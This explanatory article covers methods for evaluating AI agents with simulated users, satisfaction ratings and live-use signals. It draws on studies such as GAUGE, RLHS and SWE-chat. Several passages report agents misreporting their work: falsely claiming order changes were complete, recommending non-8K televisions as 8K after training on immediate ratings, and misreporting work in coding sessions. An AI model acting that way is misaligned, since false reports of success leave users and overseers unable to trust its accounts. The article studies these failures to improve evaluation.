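The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55 (52.1% versus 33.4%), though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because one group was white and the other Black, the researchers can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

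Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because five runs measure a task's difficulty poorly. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and in only 39.0% of those it had completed three times out of five. If the agent had failed a task all five times by bad luck, it would do better in a second set of runs with the same simulated user, so even a perfect simulator would show some gap at the extremes. Such luck can't explain why the fit was worse for some groups, because all groups did tasks from the same 18.

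The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With real users, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. Real users misunderstood things or left parts out. A good agent should be able to catch some of these mistakes, but a test with precise, obedient users gives it little chance to do so.

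Changing the simulated user's prompt improved the fit for some groups and worsened it for others. Making the simulated user less polite improved the fit for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving it an Indian name and city improved the fit for India by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city worsened the fit for Kenya by 8.6.

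### Checking a simulated user

The evaluator should first define the user's goal, which relevant facts the user knows and doesn't know, and how the user replies to any other question. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a simulated user asks an agent to pay a friend back for concert tickets, but gives the friend's name and the amount, $85, only when asked for each. A user's preferences need the same protection when the agent is supposed to infer them from past behaviour. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) uses predefined replies because a leaked preference would make the task much easier.

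A profile of the user can't replace these facts. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 people shopping with Amazon's assistant Rufus to models given those people's profiles. The models usually made the same decision as the people about whether to buy, but only about 2% of the pairs of person and model chose the same product.

Tools can help a simulated user keep some facts consistent. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated user has a simulated phone, so it can look up whether airplane mode is on. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated user in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail, where it has no tools. But having a phone doesn't stop the simulated user from talking too much. By Jain and Sandhu's criteria, all seven models they tested followed instructions less often in telecom than in retail.

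Next, someone should read a sample of the replies and compare them with the list of facts. Reviewers of MultiVerse found no violations in 97 of 100 conversations, which puts the true error rate between about 1% and 8.5%. If the simulated user can act, a program should also check its actions. In telecom, Jain and Sandhu found 54 conversations in which the simulated user had skipped a required action, and in 23 of them the judge had passed the simulated user on every criterion.

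Planting faults in simulated users also helps test whether a check on them works. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested measures on simulated users made to misbehave in ten ways, such as approving broken work, pursuing another goal or favouring one agent. Measures from three earlier studies each detected five or six of the ten faults, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. That index compares averages over many conversations, so a simulated user who asks for the wrong thing in a normal way can still score well. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

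Some users misbehaved without being told to. One asked two agents for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. The first agent delivered image files and the second delivered only prompts for making them, but the user called both results "perfect".

The evaluator should then rerun the test with other models as the user, preferably from different companies, and report the range. In retail, Jain and Sandhu's agent succeeded on 58.8% of tasks with one model as the user and 88.6% with another. If the order of two agents changes with the user, the test doesn't show which is better. Even good simulated users can get the order wrong. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used six of them to rank nine agents and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The closest match had a rank correlation of 0.67, which means 6 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the wrong order. The simulated user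 with the highest overall score reached 0.44, or 10 wrong pairs.

Finally, people should repeat a sample of the tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every subject area. With 50 conversations, a success rate near 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is small enough to expose a badly misleading simulator but too large to detect a five-point gap. The participants should also include the kinds of people who will use the agent, since an average over all participants would have hidden the difference between the two American groups.

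### When people are only acting

The people in both τ-bench studies were also following instructions. Someone paid to play a customer returning a blue shirt doesn't own the shirt, won't lose money if the agent returns the white one, and has little reason to give up after a fourth question. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) argues that role-players can't show whether simulated users make decisions like real ones, because the role-players' wish to act comes from their instructions.

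Chen used 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A model received the start of a real conversation and wrote the customer's next message. A second model rated how close the customer seemed to buying in the real and simulated messages, from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding. On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and simulated non-buyers in 13.5%. Telling the first model that it could lose interest made its messages less keen overall, but it still failed to reproduce which customers would leave without buying.

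A customer returning a shirt is more committed than someone hearing a sales pitch, so the error may be smaller for returns. It still matters for scoring questions, because simulated users and paid participants are both unlikely to leave when an agent asks too many. Participants with errands of their own would give better evidence, for example if they could spend a small budget and keep what the agent buys. The evaluator should have them write down what they want before the conversation, because the agent's suggestions may change what they remember wanting.

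## Collecting satisfaction ratings and checking them against success

A customer may give the agent five stars for returning a shirt, then change the rating to one star after seeing on the order page that it returned the wrong one. A stranger reading the transcript can't know which shirt the customer meant. To interpret a rating, an evaluator needs to know who gave it, what that person had seen and what they were asked to rate.

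### Who gives the rating

Users are the best source of satisfaction ratings because they know what they wanted and how much effort the conversation took. Onlookers can rate conversations that ended long ago, and the same onlooker can rate several agents, but they have to guess how the user felt.

Readers often disagree about which of two conversations would satisfy a user more. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the one they thought the user would find more satisfying, ignoring whether the task succeeded. They could also answer "About the same". The two readers agreed on only 47.4% of the pairs, with a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of 0.189.

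Two language models acting as judges matched the readers' answers 59.0% of the time on average, more often than the readers matched each other. A judge that always picked the most popular answer would also do this, so the result doesn't show that the models are better than the readers at judging what users feel. The models also called ties less often than people did, in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs, compared with 22% of people's ratings.

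Simulated users tend to rate their own conversations too highly. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,856 conversations between simulated users and an assistant, and 2,124 between 146 people and an assistant. The users planned trips, meals, gifts and lessons, then rated the assistant's help from 0 to 2 on detail, practical use and variety. Outside annotators also rated the simulated users' conversations.

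| Who rated | Detail | Practical use | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, own conversations | 1.997 | 1.997 | 1.908 |
| Annotators, the same conversations | 1.873 | 1.820 | 1.614 |
| People, own conversations | 1.651 | 1.573 | 1.661 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the people talked to a wider range of assistants than the simulated users did. The gap was largest for variety in meal planning, where simulated users gave an average of 1.588 and annotators 0.653. Simulated users gave the top mark for detail in 99.7% of conversations, so that rating was almost no use for telling a good assistant from a mediocre one. They also gave positive feedback during 99.6% of their conversations. People did so in 25% of theirs, and most people gave no feedback at all.

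### When to ask

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with a chatbot and rated it twice. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products' features only from the chatbot. Shoppers gave the first rating after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

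Half the shoppers used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after a conversation. The other half used one trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. The regret rate is based on whether buyers finally chose to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating, of 5 | Second rating, of 5 | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
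| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

An evaluator with only the first ratings would have called the two chatbots equal. In one example, a similar model trained on immediate ratings recommended two televisions as 8K when neither was. Liang and colleagues found in simulations that satisfaction kept rising during this kind of training while the value of the purchases fell. A company that repeatedly releases the version with the best immediate ratings could get the same result more slowly. The research used small models and paid shoppers, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere.

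Late ratings can mislead too. In Li and colleagues' study, simulated users who had checked the site gave agents lower ratings for stopping where the users had asked them to stop. Collecting ratings both before and after users check the site is therefore safer.

### What to ask, and on what scale

"How satisfied are you?" mixes the outcome with the conversation. A customer may like the agent's manner and still be annoyed about the shirt, and a single number can't show which of the two it reflects. For the shirt return, an evaluator could ask:

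| When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | What do you want to happen, and what must stay as it is? | Free text |
| When the agent finishes | How was the conversation? | 1 to 7 |
| When the agent finishes | Did the agent do what you wanted? | Yes, partly, no, can't tell |
| After seeing the order | Did the agent do what you wanted? | Yes, partly, no |
| After seeing the order | How satisfied are you with the result? | 1 to 7 |
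| After seeing the order | Would you let the agent handle your next return? Why? | Yes or no, with a reason |

The "can't tell" option is needed because customers who haven't checked the order would otherwise have to guess. If many customers change their answer from "yes" to "no" after seeing the order, the agent's final messages are probably misleading.

The description of each point on a rating scale affects the ratings. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), 776 people each talked to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes and rated it from 1 to 6. The instructions described 3 and 4 as typical performance and reserved 6 for outstanding experiences. The assistants' averages ranged from 3.34 to 4.98, which left room for a better assistant to score higher. The instructions probably lowered every rating, so the averages aren't comparable with those from a survey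 without them.

The name reported for the main question should also match the one participants saw. Gan and colleagues report "overall satisfaction", but the item on the participants' screen was "Overall Recommendation", and someone can be satisfied with an assistant and still not recommend it.

### Forty satisfied ratings

Companies often choose between versions of an agent by having simulated users talk to each version and a judge score the transcripts. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested how well such scores match actual success. They ran 25 agents, built on models from six companies, on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, which produced about 3,700 conversations, each with an end-state check.

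Three people also read and rated 150 conversations. They saw only the messages the customer would have seen and didn't know whether the task had succeeded. Bodhwani and colleagues counted a conversation as satisfied if the readers' combined rating was at least 5 out of 7. The table is calculated from their totals.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 17 | 23 | 40 |
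| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 110 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Of the 40 conversations with satisfied readers, 23 (57.5%) had failed. Across all 150 conversations, 86 had failed, a base rate of 57.3%. Knowing that readers were satisfied would therefore barely help an evaluator predict whether a conversation had failed.

Bodhwani and colleagues express the comparison as a relative risk:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{failed} \mid \text{satisfied})}{P(\text{failed})} = \frac{57.5\%}{57.3\%} \approx 1.00$$

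A value of 1 means a satisfied rating leaves the risk of failure unchanged, and a value of 0.5 means it halves the risk.

The relative risk depends on where the evaluator draws the line for "satisfied", but the area under the curve (AUC) uses the whole scale. If an evaluator picks one successful and one failed conversation at random, the AUC is the chance that the successful one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5, and ratings that always put the successful conversation higher would score 1. The readers scored 0.44, so they tended to rate failed conversations slightly higher.

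### A judge that sees the task

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models score the conversations using two prompts. In one, the model played an ordinary shopper who saw only the messages and rated how the conversation felt. In the other, it played a supervisor who also saw the task and the tool calls, and who prioritized following policy and resolving the task.

| Conversations | Rater | Failures among those accepted | Base rate | Relative risk | AUC |
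|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 150 | Three readers | 57.5% | 57.3% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| The 150 | Model as shopper | 59.5% | 57.3% | 1.04 | – |
| The 150 | Model as supervisor | 47.6% | 57.3% | 0.83 | – |
| All 25 agents | Model as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| All 25 agents | Model as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Among the 25 agents' conversations, those the supervisor accepted failed half as often as the full set. Relative risk more commonly compares a group with everyone outside it. The supervisor does better by that definition, with a relative risk of about 0.37, because roughly 54% of the conversations it didn't accept had failed.

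The readers' 57.5% and the supervisor's 20.0% aren't directly comparable because they come from different conversations. On the same 150 conversations the readers judged, the supervisor's figure was 47.6%. Seeing the task and the tool calls helped there too, but much less. The 25 agents' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, so some of the supervisor's advantage on them may come from telling weak models from strong ones.

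Bodhwani and colleagues also tested whether more than 20% of the conversations each rater marked as satisfied had failed, and every rater exceeded that limit. But with a base rate of 57.3%, a rater could exceed it and still be quite informative.

### How far the result carries

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success. That is close to right for these three readers and these conversations, but too strong as a claim about customers.

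The readers were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Readers who follow such advice will produce ratings with little connection to success. Their ratings of how helpful the agent seemed matched success no better, since 63.3% of the conversations they rated highly on that question had failed. But their five ratings mostly rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.97, so the extra questions added little.

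A customer also learns things that a reader of the conversation doesn't. In one retail task, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a purple, small, v-neck polyester shirt. The agent reported that both changes were complete, but it had missed an order, which the customer would discover when the wrong shirt arrived. The readers gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, and the supervisor gave it 7.

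The choice of conversations probably weakened the link further. The paper breaks the readers' ratings down by 12 configurations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 150 conversations seem to come from those and not from the 25 agents. The researchers had deliberately impaired four of the configurations. One had to stop after six steps and completed no tasks, yet the readers gave it an average of 4.64, the second highest of the 12. A customer left without an answer would be unlikely to rate the conversation that highly, even if it read well up to the point where it stopped.

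The simulated customers' personalities also added noise. There were six types, including an anxious customer and a skeptical negotiator. Agents succeeded in 38% of tasks with each of these two, but the model playing the customer rated the conversations 1.2 points apart.

The sample of forty conversations is also small. The 95% interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 72%, so conversations rated as satisfying could still fail noticeably less often than the rest. The ratings of all 150 conversations provide firmer evidence. Their rank correlation with success was −0.147, which makes a strong positive link unlikely in this sample.

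A rerun suggests that ratings have some value. Bodhwani and colleagues ran 216 retail conversations with each of two models playing the customer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 68% of all tasks failed, compared with 52.9% of those the model rated satisfied. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 79% and 69.8%. They present these results as confirming the gap, since the failure rates for tasks rated satisfied are both far above 20%. But with both models, those tasks failed a little less often than tasks overall.

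The 57.5% also depends on the mix of conversations, which the researchers chose, so it isn't a forecast for a real service. Their readers were satisfied with about 27% of both the successes and the failures. If the same held for a service where 10% of tasks fail, only about 10% of its satisfied customers would have had their task fail.

The gap also differed by subject. Among conversations that the model shopper rated satisfied, 24.1% of those in retail had failed, compared with 62.1% of those in airline. Each figure should be reported with the overall failure rate for its subject, since airline tasks may fail more often, and faulty answer keys like those in the original τ-bench could add to the failures counted. Pooling the two subjects can also hide a real link between satisfaction and success. If readers like airline conversations more and those fail more often, satisfaction could follow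 success within each subject but not in the combined data.

In a third subject, mathematics tutoring, 12 of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 contained a wrong answer. In one conversation rated 10 out of 10, the tutor worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. Someone who needs a tutor may not spot the error, just as a traveller may not know that a cheaper fare existed.

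### Ranking agents by their average score

The supervisor's scores matched success more closely when averaged over many conversations. The average scores put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Among the 211 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the supervisor preferred the less successful agent in only 0.9%.

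Among the 87 pairs with a smaller difference, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time (95% interval 11.6% to 50.0%), compared with 50% for a coin flip. This matters because a company choosing between last month's agent and a slightly altered one is usually comparing agents of nearly equal quality.

Some of these errors may come from the success rates rather than the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 87% of its tasks and GPT-5.5 in 84%, each with a standard error of three points, so a second test could reverse their order. Averaging the scores of four judges left the error at 31%. The error fell to 14.8% when the judge skipped pairs whose scores were too close, but the judge then ranked fewer than half of the near-equal pairs.

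A judge may also favour certain styles, or agents built on related models. Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents built on Claude higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger than for other agents. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to Claude favouring its own family, but the result would be the same if GPT-5.5 rated Claude agents too harshly. Both judges gave their highest ratings to three agents built on OpenAI models, which ranked third, seventh and ninth by success.

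Even the model shopper, which saw only messages, rated the worse agent higher in just 10.4% of the pairs that clearly differed. So average satisfaction can reveal large differences between agents even when a single rating is weak evidence of success on a single task. But sometimes an agent with a much lower success rate still gets a higher average rating. At the higher of two randomness settings, Qwen3-32B averaged a rating of 5.60 with a 37% success rate, while DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 5.53 with a 75% success rate.

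Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern with people who had used the assistants themselves. About 40% of the conversations involved tasks such as shopping, sending messages or booking flights. Across the seven assistants, the correlation between average satisfaction and the share of required steps completed was 0.87. Because there were only seven, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98.

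Unlike most customers, participants could see on a panel which required steps the assistant had completed, and they earned a $1 bonus for completing the task. Even so, they gave Qwen3-Omni a higher average rating than GPT-4o-mini-audio (3.73 versus 3.52 out of 6), although Qwen3-Omni completed fewer of the steps (36.6% versus 55.7%). Nearly a third of the complaints about GPT-4o-mini-audio mentioned its inconsistent voice or language.

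### Readers who know the goal

People reading a conversation can take the agent's success into account if they know what the user wanted. In *PIPA*, a method later renamed AURA, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to each compare six pairs of complete τ-bench conversations with different agents. The participants saw the user's goal and chose the more satisfying conversation in each pair. Kim and colleagues had also scored every agent on task completion and four aspects of its conduct, such as following the rules and giving relevant information, and averaged the five scores.

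| Tasks | Agents | Tasks completed | Average of five scores | Readers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large | 26% and 26% | 0.64 and 0.56 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Retail | Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% and 15% | 0.64 and 0.64 | Llama 3.3 70B |

In retail, the agents had equal average scores but Llama had higher completion, so it behaved worse in other respects. Readers still preferred it. In airline, completion was equal, and readers preferred the agent that behaved better during the task. Both preferences were statistically significant.

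The instructions may explain part of the difference from GAUGE. Kim and colleagues mentioned task completion as something to consider, and their sample reasons included an agent recommending the wrong items. Bodhwani and colleagues steered their readers away from it. Each half of Kim and colleagues' study also compares only two agents, which may have differed in ways the scores didn't capture. But the retail result shows that success can influence satisfaction when readers can judge whether the agent succeeded.

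### What a satisfaction rating adds

A rating covers things that an end-state check can't measure, such as the user's effort. When Kim and colleagues sorted the reasons their readers gave, short replies and completed tasks ranked highest.

Of the 621 people who complained about something in Gan and colleagues' study, 42.8% mentioned a robotic way of speaking, 23.7% a failed task, 23.0% slow replies and 17.2% replies that were too long. Only 13.2% said the assistant had misunderstood what they wanted. The assistant with the highest satisfaction also drew the most complaints about slowness, so users apparently put up with delays if the help is good.

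Ratings also reflect trust, which is valuable only if the agent deserves it. A customer might say they would let the agent handle the next return without checking. That answer is useful, but it is worrying if the agent has just returned the wrong shirt and reported success.

Low ratings can reveal preferences that nobody wrote into the task. Suppose an agent returns the blue shirt exactly as the hidden instructions require, but the customer would rather have exchanged it for a larger size. The customer is disappointed even though the database is correct. If several customers give the same reason, the evaluator should revise the intended goal.

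### Reporting satisfaction and success together

Satisfaction and success belong in a two-by-two table, never in one average. In this invented example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, user satisfied | 60 | 45 |
| Succeeded, user dissatisfied | 10 | 25 |
| Failed, user satisfied | 10 | 25 |
| Failed, user dissatisfied | 20 | 5 |

Both agents succeed in 70 tasks and satisfy 70 users, so totals and averages don't distinguish them. But Agent B leaves 25 users satisfied with a failed task, compared with 10 for Agent A. Those users have no reason to complain or check, so the mistakes may last longer. Of Agent B's satisfied users, 36% have a failed task, which is higher than its overall failure rate of 30%. Only 14% of Agent A's satisfied users have one.

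The rows where satisfaction and success disagree are worth reading first because they show false reports of success, faulty answer keys, correct refusals and unstated preferences.

The evaluator should make a separate table for each subject and state who gave the ratings, when, and what rating counts as satisfied. The evaluator should choose this cut-off in advance. Bodhwani and colleagues used 4 out of 7 for GPT-5.5 because it grades more harshly, and with GPT-5.5 as the shopper, 126 of the 150 conversations then counted as satisfied. When a rater accepts nearly every conversation, the failure rate among the accepted ones can't be far from the failure rate overall. Conversations without a rating need their own row, because leaving them out assumes that users who didn't answer felt the same as those who did.

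## Measuring satisfaction in live use

When a real customer asks an agent to return "the shirt", the evaluator has no hidden instructions specifying which shirt the customer meant. The shop's database records what the agent did, but not whether the customer wanted it. The evaluator has to infer that from what the customer does next, and often the customer does nothing.

### Seven signals and their other causes

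| Signal | Example | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating | One star after the return | The customer dislikes the shop's return fee |
| Correction | "No, the blue one" | The customer is answering the agent's question, or has had a change of mind |
| Repeated request | "Return the shirt", typed twice | The page froze, or there is a second shirt to return |
| Interruption | The customer stops the agent halfway | The agent was slow, or the customer already has what they need |
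| Undone action | The customer cancels the return | The shirt fits after all |
| Abandonment | The customer closes the chat | The job is done |
| Return visit | The customer uses the agent again next week | The first return went wrong, or the shop offers no other way to get help |

Several signals together are better evidence than one. If an agent sets up a return for a white shirt, and the customer cancels it and returns a blue one a minute later, the agent probably chose the wrong shirt. The cancellation alone would be weaker evidence, because customers cancel returns for many reasons.

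### What programmers' logs show

Much of the public evidence on these signals comes from coding agents, whose logs record what the user typed and, in some cases, what happened to the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, and they interrupted it in another 4.5%. In one session, the user asked the agent to change a README file, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, which is strong evidence of a misunderstanding.

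Most pushback is weaker evidence. A language model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, so many users evidently got what they wanted by correcting the agent.

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which the user corrected or challenged the agent. It found 16,118. The agent had misread the request in 27% of these episodes, broken an explicit instruction in 38% and misreported its own work in 23%, with some episodes in more than one group. Counting every correction as a misread request would therefore be wrong nearly three quarters of the time. Of the misreadings, 44% began with an underspecified request. For example, one user wanted a list split into pages and got endless scrolling. For 91% of all episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem.

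Interruptions have a similar mix of causes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a language model to sort 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code. About 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users already had enough help in 7% of cases, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%.

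Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns and new users in 5%, although experienced users were about twice as likely to let the agent act without approving each step. Experienced users seem to watch the agent's progress and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate can rise just because a product's users gain experience, so evaluators should compare agents among users with similar experience.

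The two sets of logs show different patterns of clarifying questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, it asked in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted slightly more often than that. The studies had different users and may have counted questions differently. Neither measured whether the questions were useful.

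How much of an agent's work users undo is also hard to interpret. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into what users saved to the project. The share was higher when the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code (65.0%) than when the user also wrote some (55.9%). The agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the users may have checked it less. Likewise, a customer who doesn't reverse a return may be content with it or may not have checked it.

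### Predicting the missing ratings

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) is a field study that tried to learn more from the few ratings that users leave. It covered over 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Whenever the agent finished a stretch of work, the chat window asked the user for a rating of one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of sessions. These 1,747 sessions averaged 4.07 stars.

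The researchers then trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features of a session, including the mood and number of the user's messages, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether anyone uploaded the code to the shared project. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings and were off by about one star on average. Three language models that read whole transcripts did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23.

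Predictions this weak say little about any one user, but they can still help to estimate an average if the real ratings correct their errors:

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

Here *Y* stands for the real ratings and *f* for the predicted ones, and a bar marks an average. Suppose 100 customers give a shop's agent an average of 4.0 stars. The model predicts 4.2 for those same customers and 3.9 for the 1,900 who left no rating. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.0 + (3.9 − 4.2) = 3.7. The model's predictions were 0.2 too high on average for the customers who left ratings, so the evaluator subtracts 0.2 from its average prediction for everyone else. A smaller λ gives the predictions less weight. At 0.5 the estimate is 3.85, and at 0 it is 4.0, the average of the real ratings. The researchers chose λ from the data to make the estimate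 as precise as possible, then subtracted one agent's estimate from the other's.

The method assumes that the model's average error is the same for silent customers as for those who rate. If the model overestimates silent customers' satisfaction by 0.6, their true average is 3.3, and the calculation would not reveal this.

### Comparing models and designs

Chen and colleagues assigned each new conversation at random to one of two versions of the agent and collected at least 150 ratings for each version. They report that satisfaction was 5.86 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.83 points lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised it by 3.1 points. The paper's full results give somewhat different figures for the models, shown here with 95% intervals:

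| Change | Ratings alone | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing the agent's plan | 5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Changing when the agent condenses its memory | 3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

Adding the predictions made the intervals nearly 40% narrower on average, and two results were statistically significant only with the predictions included. This gain is surprisingly large, because predictions that have a correlation of ρ with the ratings can at best shrink an interval to √(1 − ρ²) of its original width. A correlation of 0.29 would narrow it by at most about 4%, and a 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. Perhaps the model had already seen some of these ratings in training, which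 would make its predictions look better than they are. The GPT-5 result is the safest because it was significant on ratings alone.

The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the design around it. The ratings alone are not enough to show this, because showing the plan had a larger estimated effect on them than moving to Claude Sonnet 4.

The GPT-5 comparison also shows that abandonment is hard to recognise. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up earlier with GPT-5. But signs of misunderstanding were also less common with GPT-5, appearing in 18% of rated sessions rather than 28%, so users may have had less to correct. However, the model used to detect misunderstandings read only the users' messages, and people who give up early send fewer of them, so abandonment could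 also have lowered that figure. The message count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but GPT-5's lower ratings make abandonment more plausible.

### Where users and benchmarks disagreed

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Positive numbers in the table favour GPT-5.

| Task | Benchmark difference | Difference in user ratings |
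|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated build checks | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Testing code | 21.8 | 4.0 |
| Writing code from scratch | 19.0 | −17.9 |
| Fixing underspecified problems | 15.8 | −6.1 |
| Research | 14.6 | −7.8 |
| Fixing problems in existing code | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8 | −4.6 |

Some of these comparisons are based on as few as 35 ratings, so no single row is reliable. Across all seven, the correlation between the two columns was −0.18, compared with 0.66 for the two Claude models. The benchmark for underspecified problems was Ambig-SWE, whose simulated user answers whatever the agent asks. Real users also have to wait for the agent, and GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting, so slowness may have lowered its star ratings.

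Recorded sessions can help to close the gap between benchmarks and live use. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, turned 89 of them into tests by extracting what each user wanted and when they asked for it. A simulated user then steers a new agent towards the same goals. The score is the share of goals met, multiplied by

$$\frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1}$$

where *n* is the number of messages the real or simulated user sent after the opening request. This rewards agents that need less steering, but an answer to a clarifying question counts as a message too. If the original agent guessed correctly and needed no further messages, a new agent that asks one sensible question gets half the score.

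When 16 people who use coding agents read replays of their own sessions with three agents, 14 changed how they ranked them.

### Reading satisfaction from messages

A service can also estimate satisfaction from what customers write. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PRAISE. A language model first proposes signals of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly", and another model writes five example messages for each signal. PRAISE measures how similar each real message is to those examples, and a simple statistical model uses the similarities to classify the user as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. During training, PRAISE keeps the signals that improve its accuracy, up to a limit of 30 or 50. Once trained, it doesn't need a language model, so running it on every conversation takes little computing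 power.

On three collections of conversations about bookings, services and films, PRAISE matched the annotators' labels for 60% to 66% of messages, compared with 40% to 50% for always choosing the most common label. PRAISE is useful for spotting a trend across thousands of conversations, but too inaccurate for deciding whether a particular customer was satisfied.

PRAISE can mislead, as two of the paper's examples show. In one, an assistant says the user's dates aren't available and offers to check others. The user declines and adds "Thank you." PRAISE labels the user satisfied, mostly because of the thanks, although the user leaves without a booking.

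In the other, an assistant asks the user to confirm three concert tickets in New York, and the user replies, "No, It needs to be near Seattle, WA." PRAISE labels this user dissatisfied, partly because of the "No". But the assistant asked before buying anything, and the answer kept it from buying tickets in the wrong city. An agent trained to avoid such replies could learn not to ask. The evaluator should therefore distinguish a "no" that answers a question from one that objects to something the agent has already done.

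### Customers who stay silent

If only 5% of customers rate an agent and 80% of those are satisfied, the satisfied raters are 4% of all customers. The true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the customers who gave no rating were satisfied, to 99%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the ratings alone can't rule them out.

Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on their 15 features. Rated sessions contained noticeably more user messages but were otherwise similar. This is reassuring, but the two groups may still differ in ways the features don't capture, such as how patient users are or whether they checked the work. Any resulting bias cancels out in a comparison of two agents if it is the same for both, but not if one agent drives unhappy users away before they see the star rating. To measure the bias, the evaluator can pay a few hundred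 randomly chosen users to rate their sessions and compare their ratings with those of the volunteers.

Some users are silent because they don't know that anything went wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found them in about 63,000. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem, and the user's reaction clearly revealed the failure in only 12%.

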